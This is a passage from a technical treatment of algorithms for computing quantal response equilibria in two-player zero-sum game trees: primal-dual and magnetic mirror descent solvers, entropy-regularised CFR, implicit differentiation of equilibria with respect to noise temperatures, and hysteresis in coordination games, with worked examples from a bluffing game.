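Gradual adjustment also works as a numerical method. Ling and colleagues adapted Chambolle and Pock's primal-dual algorithm to compute nested-logit QRE in two-player zero-sum games. Each player in turn moves part of the way towards a noisy best response, and the second player responds to a forecast of the first player's strategy.

Let x_t and y_t be the realization plans after t iterations, and η the step size. Player 1 chooses x to maximise

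xᵀAy_t + Σ_h τ_h x(h)H(p(· | h)) − (1/η)D(x, x_t).

The first two terms are player 1's part of the saddle-point problem. The third penalises moving away from x_t. Its distance D is a Bregman distance, which measures how far a convex function lies above its tangent at a reference point. Ling and colleagues use the negative of the temperature-weighted dilated entropy as the convex function, which gives

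D(x, x_t) = Σ_h τ_h x(h) Σ_a p(a | h) log(p(a | h)/p_t(a | h)).

With this choice, the penalty splits across information sets in the same way as the entropy does. A squared Euclidean distance would not, and each step would then need an iterative solver of its own. Here an upward pass through the tree solves the problem exactly:

Q(h, a) = (Ay_t)(a) + Σ V(h′), summed over the player's next information sets h′ after a

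V(h) = τ_h(1 + 1/η) log Σ_a p_t(a | h)^(1/(1+η)) · exp(ηQ(h, a)/((1 + η)τ_h))

p(a | h) ∝ p_t(a | h)^(1/(1+η)) · exp(ηQ(h, a)/((1 + η)τ_h)).

A downward pass multiplies the choice probabilities along each path to give x_{t+1}. The last formula is a weighted average, on a logarithmic scale, of the previous choice probabilities and the logit response, which has weight η/(1 + η), or 1/11 when η = 0.1. As η goes to infinity, the formula approaches the undamped logit response.

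The algorithm then extrapolates by assuming that player 1 will make the same move again:

x̃ = 2x_{t+1} − x_t.

Player 2 makes the corresponding smoothed response to x̃, and the next iteration begins. Some entries of x̃ may be negative, but this is harmless because the method uses x̃ only to compute Aᵀx̃.

In the bluffing game with η and all temperatures equal to 1, player 1's logit response to uniform play has log-odds of 1.25 for betting with High and 0.25 for betting with Low. Starting from uniform play, player 1 moves halfway to this response in log-odds, which gives betting probabilities of 0.651 and 0.531. Extrapolation repeats the change in each probability, giving 0.803 and 0.562. Player 2's smoothed response to these extrapolated probabilities is to call with probability 0.555.

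The formula for the smoothed response in the paper's main text mistakenly adds the term for the previous strategy instead of subtracting it, and omits the division by η. The version above follows from the paper's own definition of D. An implementation of the printed formula could converge and look correct, but any point it converged to would be an equilibrium at (1 + 2η)/η times the intended temperatures, or 12 times when η = 0.1.

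### Timings against Newton's method

Ling and colleagues timed the solver on one-round and two-round versions of the random games they used for Newton's method. They drew payoffs uniformly from [−10, 10] and a temperature for each information set from [0.9, 1.1]. They set η to 0.1 and ran 50 trials of each size on identical cloud machines.

To match accuracy, the first-order method was run until it reached the duality gap of the Newton's method solution, or 10⁻¹² where that gap was close to numerical precision. The first-order method was often more than ten times as fast, and its advantage grew with the size of the game.

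This stopping rule is demanding for the first-order method, since Newton's last step often reduces the error far below its tolerance. But the test also favoured the first-order method, because the Newton solver used general-purpose linear algebra that did not exploit the separate subgames, and the temperatures were moderate. For a payoff table, a standard sufficient condition for convergence is that η is at most the lowest temperature divided by the largest absolute payoff. This bound is about 0.1 in these games, but would be about 0.01 if the temperatures were ten times lower. The timings therefore support the first-order method for large games with moderate noise, but do not show how it compares with Newton's method when play is close to best response.

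Ling and colleagues also use the solver to compute derivatives of the equilibrium. In this computation, the unknowns are changes in strategy, and the entropy terms become quadratic.

### Magnetic mirror descent

The convergence theory for the primal-dual method mainly concerns the average of all the strategies visited. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, proved a stronger result for a simpler algorithm, magnetic mirror descent. Both players update at the same time and nobody extrapolates. In a payoff table, each player's rule is

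p_{t+1}(a) ∝ [p_t(a) · exp(ηU(a))]^(1/(1+ητ)),

where U(a) is the current expected payoff of action a. This is again a logarithmic average of the previous strategy and the logit response, with ητ in the role that η played in the primal-dual method. In a game tree, the players update realization plans using dilated entropy, with the same two passes as before.

The "magnet" is the strategy towards which the entropy term pulls each player. In a payoff table it is usually uniform play, though a different magnet could represent a player's habits. In a tree, the magnet for plan QRE must be uniform over whole plans rather than at each decision. In the earlier one-player tree with three equal endings, a magnet that is uniform at each decision gives Out a probability of 1/2, whereas plan QRE gives it 1/3.

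The proof tracks the Bregman distance B from the equilibrium z* to the current pair of strategies z_t, here using dilated entropy without temperature weights. Three things affect the distance in one step:

- The players respond to payoffs at z_t rather than z_{t+1}. The resulting error is at most ηL times the length of the step times the remaining distance to z*, where L is the largest absolute entry of the payoff matrix.
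- The payoff terms at z_{t+1} cancel between the players, because the game is zero-sum.
- The entropy pulls both players towards z*, with a strength proportional to ητ.

If η is at most τ/L², part of the entropy's pull absorbs the error from outdated payoffs. The rest gives

B(z*; z_{t+1}) ≤ B(z*; z_t)/(1 + ητ).

The distance therefore shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step, so convergence is linear. The guaranteed rate slows quickly as the temperature τ falls. With L = 1 and the largest permitted step, the bound halves at every step when τ = 1, but takes 231 steps to fall tenfold when τ = 0.1.

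For trees, the permitted step size η also depends on μ, the strong-convexity constant of dilated entropy. Sokota and colleagues' argument gives η ≤ τμ²/L², but their stated bound omits μ². In the bluffing game μ is 1/2, so the proven limit is a quarter of the stated one. This affects only the guarantee, since their tree experiments used the larger step and still converged.

Sokota and colleagues state the result for a single temperature, but their proof also covers nested-logit QRE. The temperature-weighted entropy can be both the regulariser and the function that defines the distance, because its curvature is at least the lowest temperature times that of ordinary dilated entropy.

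The plan QRE experiments with magnetic mirror descent used Kuhn poker, a small version of the board game Dark Hex, liar's dice with four-sided dice, and Leduc poker, which has 9,300 non-terminal histories. In the first two games, the strategies approached Gambit's solutions at a linear rate. The other two were too large for Gambit's plan QRE solver on the hardware used, but the duality gap of the regularised game also fell at a linear rate. In four payoff tables taken from the board game Diplomacy, magnetic mirror descent converged faster than two earlier algorithms with similar guarantees. All three converged faster with steps larger than the theory allows.

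A simultaneous update is not necessarily the fastest choice. The table applies a linear approximation to the bluffing game at precision 10, close to the equilibrium, and uses the best step size for each version:

| Update | Weight on logit response | Error left after one step | Steps to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players at once | 0.08 | 0.96 | 54 |
| In turn, with extrapolation | 0.28 | 0.72 | 7 |
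| In turn, no extrapolation | 0.44 | 0.56 | 4 |

Taking turns gives most of the gain, because player 2 then responds to what player 1 has just done. Extrapolation slows convergence slightly here, although Chambolle and Pock's convergence proof relies on it. A user would not know the best step in advance. All three weights are larger than the general theory permits for this game.

### The same update for agent QRE

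Magnetic mirror descent can also update the choice probabilities at each information set directly:

p_{t+1}(a | h) ∝ [p_t(a | h) · exp(ηU(h, a))]^(1/(1+ητ)).

A strategy profile that this update leaves unchanged is an agent QRE if U(h, a) is the expected payoff conditional on reaching h, with ordinary continuation values. Sokota and colleagues used η = τ/10 and compared the results with Gambit's agent QREs. The strategies converged in all four games at every temperature tested. The error sometimes rose but fell roughly linearly over long periods.

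No theorem guarantees that first-order methods converge to an agent QRE. The convergence proof for plan QRE requires writing the equilibrium as a single min-max problem with linear payoffs, and agent QRE can't be written that way. A candidate solution is still easy to check. An agent QRE is a fixed point of the logit response, so one pass over the tree is enough to compute how far each choice probability is from its logit response.

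With the soft continuation values of regularised learning, the same update aims at a different equilibrium. One version, which Sokota and colleagues call a MiniMaxEnt equilibrium, also charges each player for the opponent's entropy, to keep the game zero-sum. Betting in the bluffing game then has an extra cost, because it gives player 2 a decision to make. At temperature 1 the three equilibria are:

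| Equilibrium | High bets | Low bets | Player 2 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan QRE | 0.786 | 0.526 | 0.598 |
| Agent QRE | 0.932 | 0.539 | 0.614 |
| MiniMaxEnt | 0.868 | 0.405 | 0.568 |

The penalty lowers the bluffing rate from 54% to 40%. It is mathematically useful, but it makes little sense as a description of how a person decides whether to bluff.

### Regret minimisation and policy gradients

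Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which underlies several of the strongest poker programs, runs a small learning algorithm at each information set. After each iteration, the algorithm receives each action's counterfactual value, which is its reach-weighted payoff given the players' current strategies. It keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the player's strategy, and plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. In a zero-sum game, the average of the players' realization plans approaches a Nash equilibrium.

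An algorithm can compute plan QRE or nested-logit QRE by adding τ_h times the entropy of the choice to the objective at each information set and including this term in the value passed up the tree. Milec and colleagues credit Farina, Kroer and Sandholm with showing in 2019 that the CFR framework can compute quantal response equilibria. Sokota and colleagues note that the guarantee in that work applies to the average strategies, so a program must store the average. It must average realization plans, because a simple average of choice probabilities would give too much weight to iterations that rarely reached an information set.

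Recent research tries to remove the averaging, usually aiming for Nash equilibrium. *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) describes two approaches. Optimistic methods predict the next payoffs from the last ones, but their guarantees often require steps so small that the methods are slow in practice. Regularised methods change the rewards to stop the cycling. One of these, RTCFR+, had no convergence proof for game trees. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) also takes the regularised approach.

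Without entropy, the current strategy can fail to converge. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching* (2026) tests three payoff tables on which the current strategy of regret matching+, the learning rule in the fast CFR variant CFR+, never converges. A version that predicts payoffs still fails to converge on two of them. The paper also tests its own alternative on Kuhn and Leduc poker, which are outside the payoff-table setting.

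Policy-gradient methods replace the table of probabilities with a neural network and estimate payoffs from sampled games. They can handle trees too large to traverse, but the guarantees above no longer apply. Sokota and colleagues turned PPO, a standard algorithm, into a version of magnetic mirror descent by changing its penalty for moving away from the previous strategy. In a larger version of Dark Hex and in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where players cannot see each other's marks, the modified PPO was much harder to exploit than ordinary PPO or an earlier self-play method. They estimated exploitability by training an opponent for 10 million steps. A better opponent might have exploited the strategies more, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the exploitability estimates themselves.

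### Holding the temperature fixed or lowering it

A method that holds the temperature fixed converges to a quantal response equilibrium, which a perfect opponent can usually exploit. To reach a Nash equilibrium, one can either lower the temperature as the algorithm runs or keep it constant and slowly move the magnet toward the current strategy.

Sokota and colleagues tried both lowering the temperature and moving the magnet. In Leduc poker, they set the temperature at iteration t to 5/√t, so it fell to 0.05 after 10,000 iterations. Both versions approached Nash equilibrium at speeds similar to or better than ordinary CFR, and the moving magnet was sometimes much faster than the falling temperature. CFR+ was the fastest. These results are empirical, without a convergence proof. *NashDreamer* (2026), which learns a model of the game and uses magnetic mirror descent as one of its two optimisers,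 still reports no known convergence result for either approach. *NashPG* (2025) also aims for Nash equilibrium, using a policy-gradient method that repeatedly refines its regularisation.

An economist fitting laboratory data needs a quantal response equilibrium at a given temperature, not a Nash equilibrium, because the temperature is part of the model. Stopping a Nash solver early while it is lowering the temperature does not reliably give this equilibrium, since the strategies may lag behind the temperature. The solver has to hold the temperature constant until the strategies converge.

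### Weights chosen for speed

A first-order method is faster when the function behind its Bregman distance curves strongly in every direction but varies little over the whole strategy set. When that function is dilated entropy, both properties depend on its weights. Hoda and co-workers proved that suitable weights give it some positive curvature on any tree, but they calculated explicit bounds only for trees with a uniform structure. *Faster algorithms for extensive-form game solving via improved smoothing functions* (Kroer, Waugh and colleagues, 2018) gave a rule for choosing the weights on any tree.

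In its simplest form, the rule gives each of the player's last information sets a weight of 2. For each earlier information set, it adds up the weights of the player's next information sets after each action, takes the largest total, doubles it and adds 2. The weight for the player's first decision is the largest total plus 1. If a player decides three times, and each of the first two decisions leads to ten possible information sets, one for each new card, the weights are 421, 42 and 2, from first to last.

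Decisions near the root need large weights because changing one alters the probability of every sequence that follows. The rule's weights guarantee a strong-convexity constant of 1/M, where M is the largest possible sum of the player's sequence probabilities. The previous bound used the total number of information sets instead of M. In a game where players alternate and each has three moves with three actions per move, M is on the order of 3³ = 27, while the number of information sets is on the order of 3⁶ = 729.

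Kroer and colleagues used the weights in Nesterov's excessive gap technique, which gradually removes the smoothing and reaches accuracy ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, compared with a guarantee proportional to 1/ε² for CFR. In their experiments on enlarged versions of Leduc poker and a security game, the technique beat CFR after some tuning of the weights, but CFR+ was still faster. They attribute CFR+'s advantage entirely to its more aggressive steps.

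None of these weights describes how carefully anybody plays. If they replaced the temperatures in the objective, the solver would find a different equilibrium. But they can still speed up the search for a nested-logit QRE if they appear only in the distance. With weight β_h in the distance and temperature τ_h in the objective, the smoothed response at h is

p(a | h) ∝ exp([Q(h, a) + (β_h/η) log p_t(a | h)] / (τ_h + β_h/η)).

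When p equals p_t, the terms in β_h cancel, leaving the logit rule at temperature τ_h. The distance weights therefore affect only the path of the iterates and how fast they converge. The convergence proof for magnetic mirror descent still applies, but the guaranteed rate depends on the smallest ratio τ_h/β_h, so weights designed for Nash solvers may not be best at fixed temperatures.

### Choosing a solver

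The solvers differ in the equilibrium they find as much as in their speed:

| Method | Equilibrium | Games | Main cost per step | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated logit response | Plan or agent QRE | Any number of players | Payoffs of every action | Converges at low precision, can cycle above it |
| Damped Newton | Nested-logit QRE | Two-player zero-sum | Solving a linear system | Converges from any valid start, very fast near the solution |
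| Path-following | Plan or agent QRE | Any number of players | Factorising a Jacobian | Follows the principal branch in almost all games, with no useful time limit |
| Primal-dual | Nested-logit QRE | Two-player zero-sum | Two sparse products and tree passes | Average strategies converge if the step is small enough |
| Magnetic mirror descent, realization plans | Plan or nested-logit QRE | Two-player zero-sum | Two sparse products and tree passes | Current strategies converge linearly if the step is small enough |
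| Magnetic mirror descent, behaviour strategies | Agent QRE | Tested on two-player zero-sum | A pass over the tree | None, but converged in all tests |
| CFR with entropy | Plan or nested-logit QRE | Two-player zero-sum | A pass over the tree | Average strategies converge |
| Excessive gap technique | Nash | Two-player zero-sum | Sparse products and tree passes | Error proportional to 1/steps |

For plan QRE or nested-logit QRE in a small zero-sum game, Newton's method is a strong choice. Because it converges quickly near the solution, it is also useful for refining the result of a first-order method. In a large zero-sum game, the primal-dual method and magnetic mirror descent are the natural choices. For general games that are small enough, path-following is safer because it can trace equilibria that repeated responses would miss.

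Large trees with more than two players remain difficult. A first-order method may still converge to a quantal response equilibrium, and checking that it has done so takes little computation. However, the check cannot determine whether the equilibrium lies on the principal branch or whether other equilibria exist at the same precision.

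## How the equilibrium moves when one noise parameter changes

The solvers described so far take every temperature as given. Predicting what happens when a player becomes more careful at one decision, or fitting temperatures to observed play, also requires the derivative of the equilibrium with respect to a single τ_h. This derivative can be estimated by solving the game twice at slightly different values of τ_h, or computed exactly by implicit differentiation, which requires one solved equilibrium and one system of linear equations.

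### Differentiating the equilibrium conditions

Write the equilibrium conditions of a two-player zero-sum game as F(z, τ) = 0, where z contains both realization plans and the multipliers on the flow constraints. When τ_h changes, z must change in a way that keeps F at zero:

K · ∂z/∂τ_h = −∂F/∂τ_h.

K is the matrix from Newton's method, evaluated at the equilibrium. This step relies on the implicit function theorem. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states that if F is continuously differentiable and K is invertible, then z is a differentiable function of the temperatures near that solution. Nested-logit QRE meets both conditions at any positive temperatures, so the derivative exists.

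The temperature τ_h enters F only through the entropy at h, which contributes −τ_h Σ_a x(a) log(x(a)/x(h)) to player 1's objective. Differentiating the sum with respect to each sequence probability gives a vector κ_h with these entries:

- 1 + log(x(a)/x(h)) for each action a at h
- −1 for the player's own action leading to h, if there is one
- 0 for every other action.

The −1 appears because x(h) is in the denominator of every logarithm at h, and the ratios x(a)/x(h) sum to 1. The right-hand side of the linear system is κ_h in player 1's rows and zero elsewhere. For an information set k of player 2, it is −κ_k in player 2's rows. Ling and colleagues derived the same vector in 2019. As in Newton's method, the constants 1 and −1 affect only the multiplier at h, so omitting them gives the same derivatives for both players' strategies.

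If the opponent's play stays fixed, raising τ_h has two effects. It flattens the choice at h:

∂p(a | h)/∂τ_h = −p(a | h) · [log p(a | h) + H(h)]/τ_h,

where H(h) is the entropy of the choice there. It also raises the soft value V(h) at a rate of H(h), which makes the player more likely to take the actions that lead to h.

The sign of the second effect depends on the definition of equilibrium. In the earlier one-player tree, Out and Left have a payoff of 1 and Right has a payoff of 0. With both temperatures at 1, raising the temperature of the later choice in nested-logit QRE increases the probability of In, which leads to that choice, at a rate of 0.142 per unit of temperature. In agent QRE, it lowers this probability at a rate of 0.048 per unit, because the first agent expects more mistakes later.

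### Nine derivatives in the bluffing game

It helps to write the equilibrium conditions in log-odds. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) uses the general relation for payoff tables: the logarithm of the ratio of two choice probabilities, multiplied by the temperature, equals the difference in expected payoff. Let ℓ_H, ℓ_L and ℓ_2 be the log-odds of betting High, betting Low and calling. Then

τ_H ℓ_H = (2 + q)/2

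τ_L ℓ_L = (2 − 3q)/2

τ_2 ℓ_2 = (3p_L − p_H)/2.

When all temperatures are 1, the log-odds are 1.299, 0.103 and 0.396. A small change Δ in log-odds changes a probability p by p(1 − p)Δ, so the derivatives with respect to τ_H solve

−5.94 Δp_H + 0.5 Δq = 1.299

−4.01 Δp_L − 1.5 Δq = 0

0.5 Δp_H − 1.5 Δp_L + 4.16 Δq = 0.

The solution is the first column of the table, which gives changes in probability per unit of temperature. The other columns use the same matrix with different right-hand sides.

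| | Noise at High | Noise at Low | Player 2's noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| High bets | −0.217 | −0.001 | −0.007 |
| Low bets | −0.009 | −0.023 | +0.031 |
| Player 2 calls | +0.023 | −0.008 | −0.083 |

More noise in player 1's choice with a High card makes player 1 fold it more often. A bet is then weaker evidence of a High card, so player 2 calls more often and player 1 bluffs less. More noise in player 2's choice lowers the calling rate towards one half, which makes bluffing more profitable.

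The three effects on bluffing almost cancel, so raising all the temperatures together changes the bluffing rate by only −0.0002 per unit. This is why the rate is near its peak at a precision of 1. A researcher who varied only a common precision could conclude that noise hardly affects bluffing at this point, although player 2's noise alone has a clear effect.

Solving the game again at τ_H = 0.9 and τ_H = 1.1 provides a check:

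| τ_H | Low bets | Player 2 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.526751 | 0.595261 |
| 1.0 | 0.525836 | 0.597710 |
| 1.1 | 0.525029 | 0.599867 |

Dividing the difference between the first and last rows by 0.2 gives slopes of −0.00861 and 0.02303. The exact derivatives are −0.00859 and 0.02297. Changing the temperature in both directions is more accurate than using only the last two rows, which would give 0.02157 for calling, 6% too low. The equilibria must also be computed accurately, because a 1% change in τ_H moves the calling rate by only 0.0002, which a solver that stops at a residual of 10⁻³ could miss.

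### One solve for every temperature

Each column of the table of derivatives requires solving the linear system once. A game with thousands of information sets therefore requires thousands of solves, but they can all use the same factorisation of K.

Often one needs the derivatives of only a single number L, such as the log-likelihood of some data, with respect to every temperature. The adjoint method then needs just one solution. Let g be the vector of derivatives of L with respect to z, with zeros for the multipliers. By the chain rule,

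∂L/∂τ_h = gᵀK⁻¹κ_h.

Instead of computing K⁻¹κ_h for each h, one computes K⁻¹g once and multiplies it by every κ_h. This works with the same matrix because K is symmetric, a property that Ling and colleagues used in 2018 to differentiate with respect to payoffs. Let r be player 1's part of the solution and s player 2's part. Because r satisfies the flow constraints with zero on the right-hand side, the constants in κ_h cancel, leaving

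∂L/∂τ_h = Σ_a r(a) log p(a | h).

For player 2, the formula uses s and has a minus sign. Each temperature therefore costs one short sum.

In the bluffing game, let L be the calling rate. The adjoint solution is 0.0177 for betting High, −0.0785 for betting Low and 0.2100 for calling. Multiplying these by 1.299, 0.103 and −0.396 respectively gives 0.023, −0.008 and −0.083. These products form the last row of the table of derivatives, whereas an ordinary solve would give a column.

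The reversed entropy signs in the 2019 paper's matrix change the answer at this step. The matrix gives the correct effect for the opponent's temperature but the wrong sign for the effect of the player's own temperature, so the program would report that more noise for player 2 raises the calling rate by 0.083. A finite-difference check reveals the error.

### Derivatives from tree passes

In a large game, even one direct solution of the adjoint system may need too much memory. Ling and colleagues avoid it by treating the system as the optimality conditions of another saddle-point problem, which they print with the correct signs. In the conventions used here, it is

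max over r, min over s: rᵀAs − ½rᵀΨr + ½sᵀΦs − g_xᵀr − g_yᵀs,

subject to Er = 0 and Fs = 0. Here g_x and g_y are the parts of g that belong to the two players, and Ψ and Φ are the entropy Hessians at the equilibrium. The problem resembles a game in which the players choose small changes of strategy instead of probabilities, so r and s can have negative entries. Because both Hessians are positive definite, the solution is unique.

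The primal-dual method that computes the equilibrium also solves this problem. For a fixed s, player 1's best r comes from two passes over the tree. With c = As − g_x, the upward pass computes

C(a) = c(a) + Σ C̄(h′), summed over the player's next information sets h′ after a

C̄(h) = Σ_a p(a | h)C(a).

The downward pass then computes

r(a) = p(a | h)r(h) + x(a)[C(a) − C̄(h)]/τ_h,

where r(h) is the entry for the player's action leading to h, or zero if there is none. These passes have the same structure as those for the equilibrium, with a plain average in place of the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Each iteration moves r a fraction η/(1 + η) of the way to this response, using a quadratic distance built from Ψ, and player 2 then responds to an extrapolated r. Apart from multiplying by the payoff matrix, an iteration takes time proportional to the number of actions.

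Ling and colleagues timed this derivative computation separately, on the same kind of random games with up to three rounds. As with computing the equilibrium, the first-order method was often more than ten times as fast as the direct approach, and its advantage grew with the size of the game. In the three-round game with 17 actions, the direct solve needed over 10 gigabytes of memory, while the first-order method finished in under a minute with no noticeable increase in memory use.

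The general-purpose linear algebra and the moderate temperatures favoured the first-order method, as they did in the equilibrium timings. That method should still use less memory than a direct solver in games with hidden cards, where the direct solver has fewer separate subgames to exploit.

### Why mixing tracks the opponent's noise

The signs in the bluffing game change as play approaches Nash equilibrium. At temperature 1, noise at Low slightly reduces calling. Near zero temperature, it increases calling by 0.46 per unit. Rearranging the log-odds equations for Low and for player 2 explains the change:

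q = 2/3 − (2/3)τ_L ℓ_L

p_L = p_H/3 + (2/3)τ_2 ℓ_2.

Player 1's temperature appears in the equation for player 2's calling rate, and player 2's in the equation for player 1's bluffing rate.

Players who mix in Nash equilibrium are indifferent between their actions, but logit players need a payoff gap to mix in nearly the same proportions. At low temperatures player 1 bluffs with about one Low card in three, so the odds of bluffing are about 1 to 2. A logit player bluffs at those odds only if bluffing earns τ_L log 2 less than folding, in reach-weighted payoffs. Only a change in player 2's calling rate can create that gap, and the rate must rise by (2/3)τ_L log 2, or 0.46τ_L. Similarly, player 2 calls twice as often as they fold only if calling pays τ_2 log 2 more than folding, which requires player 1's bluffing rate to rise by 0.46τ_2.

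At temperature 1, Low bets slightly more than half the time, so ℓ_L is positive and the effect on calling has the opposite sign. The table shows how the derivatives change as all three temperatures fall together:

| Temperature | Calling, per unit of noise at Low | Bluffing, per unit of player 2's noise | Bluffing, per unit of noise at Low | Last effect if calling stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
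| 1 | −0.008 | +0.031 | −0.023 | −0.026 |
| 0.1 | +0.277 | +0.510 | +0.087 | +1.07 |
| 0.01 | +0.447 | +0.475 | +0.014 | +15.0 |
| Limit | +0.462 | +0.462 | 0 | No limit |

At low temperatures, noise in player 1's choice at Low changes how often player 2 calls but has almost no effect on how often player 1 bluffs. A high calling rate could therefore be evidence of noise in player 1's bluffing rather than carelessness by player 2.

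### Opponents damp the response

The last two columns of that table differ because player 2 reacts. If player 1's temperature at Low rose from 0.01 and player 2 did not react, player 1 would bluff much more. But more bluffing makes calling more profitable, so player 2 calls more, which makes bluffing less profitable. At a temperature of 0.01, this feedback makes the change in bluffing about 1,100 times smaller.

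For player 2's own noise, the calculation is especially simple. The response of the calling rate equals its response to a fixed player 1, divided by 1 + φ, where

φ = [q(1 − q)/τ_2] · [(9/4) · p_L(1 − p_L)/τ_L + (1/4) · p_H(1 − p_H)/τ_H].

With equal temperatures, φ is the same factor that determines whether repeated logit responses converge. It is 0.145 at temperature 1, 11.3 at 0.1 and about 1,100 at 0.01. Strong feedback makes repeated responses cycle but also makes the equilibrium less sensitive to the player's own noise.

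The damping holds in every two-player zero-sum game. For small changes that respect the flow constraints, player 2's reaction to a change Δx is Δy = −Φ⁻¹AᵀΔx. Substituting it into player 1's conditions gives

(Ψ + AΦ⁻¹Aᵀ)Δx = −κ_h.

Without the opponent's reaction, the equation would be ΨΔx = −κ_h. The reaction adds the matrix AΦ⁻¹Aᵀ, which has no negative eigenvalues, so it can reduce −κ_hᵀΔx but never increase it. This quantity is the rate at which x(h)H(h), player 1's entropy at h weighted by the probability that player 1 plays to reach h, rises with τ_h. Raising τ_h therefore never lowers player 1's weighted entropy at h, and the opponent's reaction never makes the increase larger.

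### Coordination games amplify it

When players want to match each other's choices, feedback works in the opposite direction. Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, study a game with two actions. If both players choose the first action, player 1 earns 10 and player 2 earns 2. If both choose the second, they earn 5 and 4. Otherwise neither earns anything. With p₁ and p₂ as the probabilities of the first action,

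p₁ = 1/(1 + exp(−(15p₂ − 5)/τ₁))

p₂ = 1/(1 + exp(−(6p₁ − 4)/τ₂)).

If player 1 becomes noisier and chooses the first action more often, that action becomes more attractive to player 2, and player 2's reaction makes it more attractive to player 1. Player 1's total response is the response to a fixed player 2 divided by 1 − φ, where φ is now the product of the slopes of the two players' reactions:

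φ = 90 · p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)/(τ₁τ₂).

Suppose that τ₂ is 2 and both players start out mostly choosing the second action. As player 1's temperature rises, the equilibrium changes as follows:

| τ₁ | Player 1 chooses the first action | φ | Response per unit of τ₁, player 2 fixed | Total response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.049 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 1.30 | 0.125 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 1.50 | 0.230 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 1.28 |
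| 1.51 | 0.258 | 1.00 | 0.13 | No limit |

As τ₁ approaches about 1.51, the response with player 2's strategy held fixed hardly changes, but the total response grows without limit. At that value, φ reaches 1, the Jacobian becomes singular, and this equilibrium merges with another and disappears. In the only remaining equilibrium, player 1 chooses the first action 98% of the time. The implicit function theorem no longer applies at this point, and predictions based on it become misleading shortly before. At τ₁ = 1.5, the derivative implies that raising the temperature by 0.05 would move p₁ from 0.23 to about 0.29, but p₁ actually jumps to 0.98.

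Lowering the temperature τ₁ back to 1 does not reverse the jump. Player 1 now chooses the first action 99.7% of the time, compared with 5% at the start. This dependence on past parameters, called hysteresis, requires the players to stay close to their current equilibrium for as long as it exists. Yang and colleagues model players who adjust through a form of Q-learning, and prove that this process converges to an equilibrium in every two-player, two-action game if both temperatures are positive.

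In *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, Wolpert and co-workers apply the same idea to taxes. A proportional tax on a player's payoffs has the same effect on choices as a lower precision. In the game above, a temporary tax of just over 34% on player 1 would be enough to cause the jump, and the players would remain in the new equilibrium after the tax ended. Their combined payoff would then be higher than before, although player 2 prefers coordinating on the second action. In versions of the battle of the sexes, Wolpert and co-workers also find paths of gradually changing tax rates that leave both players better off at the end. Some of these paths raise both players' payoffs at every step, while others temporarily lower one player's payoff.

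Through the same mechanism, if players are near the edge where their equilibrium disappears, a small accidental change in a parameter can move them to a worse equilibrium, and undoing the change may not bring them back. Wolpert and co-workers suggest that a society may do better to stay away from such edges, even if this lowers expected payoffs. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, find similar abrupt changes when learning agents alter how much they explore. *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics* (2019) illustrates such changes in the battle of the sexes by varying each player's precision separately.

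These are model predictions, and they depend on how players adjust. A group that can communicate might switch to the better equilibrium without any change in noise, while inexperienced players might leave their current equilibrium early. The results do show that derivatives need more care outside zero-sum games, where several equilibria may exist, each with its own derivatives. A path-following solver already computes most of what these derivatives require, because the Jacobian that gives the tangent along the common-precision path also gives the response to a single temperature. Bland and Turocy report that calculating the payoffs in that Jacobian takes most of the running time, so the extra derivatives should add little to it.

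### The regularised value and the actual payoff

In a zero-sum game, one derivative needs no linear system. Let G be the value of the saddle-point problem for nested-logit QRE, which is player 1's expected payoff plus player 1's weighted entropy terms minus player 2's. Then

∂G/∂τ_h = x(h)H(p(· | h)) for player 1's information sets

∂G/∂τ_k = −y(k)H(p(· | k)) for player 2's.

This is an envelope formula. Changing τ_h also changes x and y, but both are already optimal, so small changes in them have no first-order effect on G, and only the direct effect of the temperature remains. *The stochastic field of aggregate utilities and its saddle conjugate* (2013) proves one such theorem for saddle points and notes that Milgrom and Segal had proved another, which requires compact strategy sets. Milgrom and Segal's version fits here because the sets of realization plans are closed and bounded.

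The actual payoff does not follow this formula, because the equilibrium strategies are not optimal once the entropy terms are removed. Its derivative needs the changes in p_H, p_L and q calculated earlier. At temperature 1 in the bluffing game, G is 0.612 and player 1's expected payoff is 0.075. Per unit of temperature, they change as follows:

| Temperature raised | Regularised value G | Player 1's expected payoff |
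|---|---|---|
| High | +0.520 | −0.292 |
| Low | +0.692 | 0.000 |
| Player 2's | −0.674 | +0.027 |

More noise at High raises G because G includes a benefit from randomness, but it lowers player 1's expected payoff because player 1 folds good cards more often. As with continuation values, G is the better measure of how well a player is doing if the disturbances are real gains, and the expected payoff is better if they are mistakes. Ichikawa also distinguishes an average payoff from a "free energy" that includes entropy.

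At low temperatures, where High almost always bets, combining the equations for q and p_L gives player 1's expected payoff as

1/3 + (2/3)τ_L τ_2 ℓ_L ℓ_2.

If either temperature is zero, player 1's payoff is exactly the Nash value of 1/3, which is why player 1 gained nothing by best-responding to a noisy player 2 in the quantal Nash equilibrium. If both temperatures are small and positive, the payoff is below 1/3 because ℓ_L is negative and ℓ_2 is positive.

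Near this limit, player 2 can benefit from being noisier. When all temperatures are 0.1, raising player 2's temperature lowers player 1's payoff at a rate of 0.011 per unit of temperature. Player 1 reacts by bluffing more, although a bluff earns less than folding at this calling rate. Wolpert and co-workers find a similar effect in the battle of the sexes with the signs of the payoffs reversed, where one player gains by becoming less rational. In both games the benefit comes entirely from the other player's reaction, so it would disappear if that player did not know the noise had increased.

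## Estimating noise parameters from observed play

The standard way to estimate players' temperatures from their observed choices is maximum likelihood, which picks the temperatures whose equilibrium makes those choices most probable.

### Maximum likelihood over equilibria

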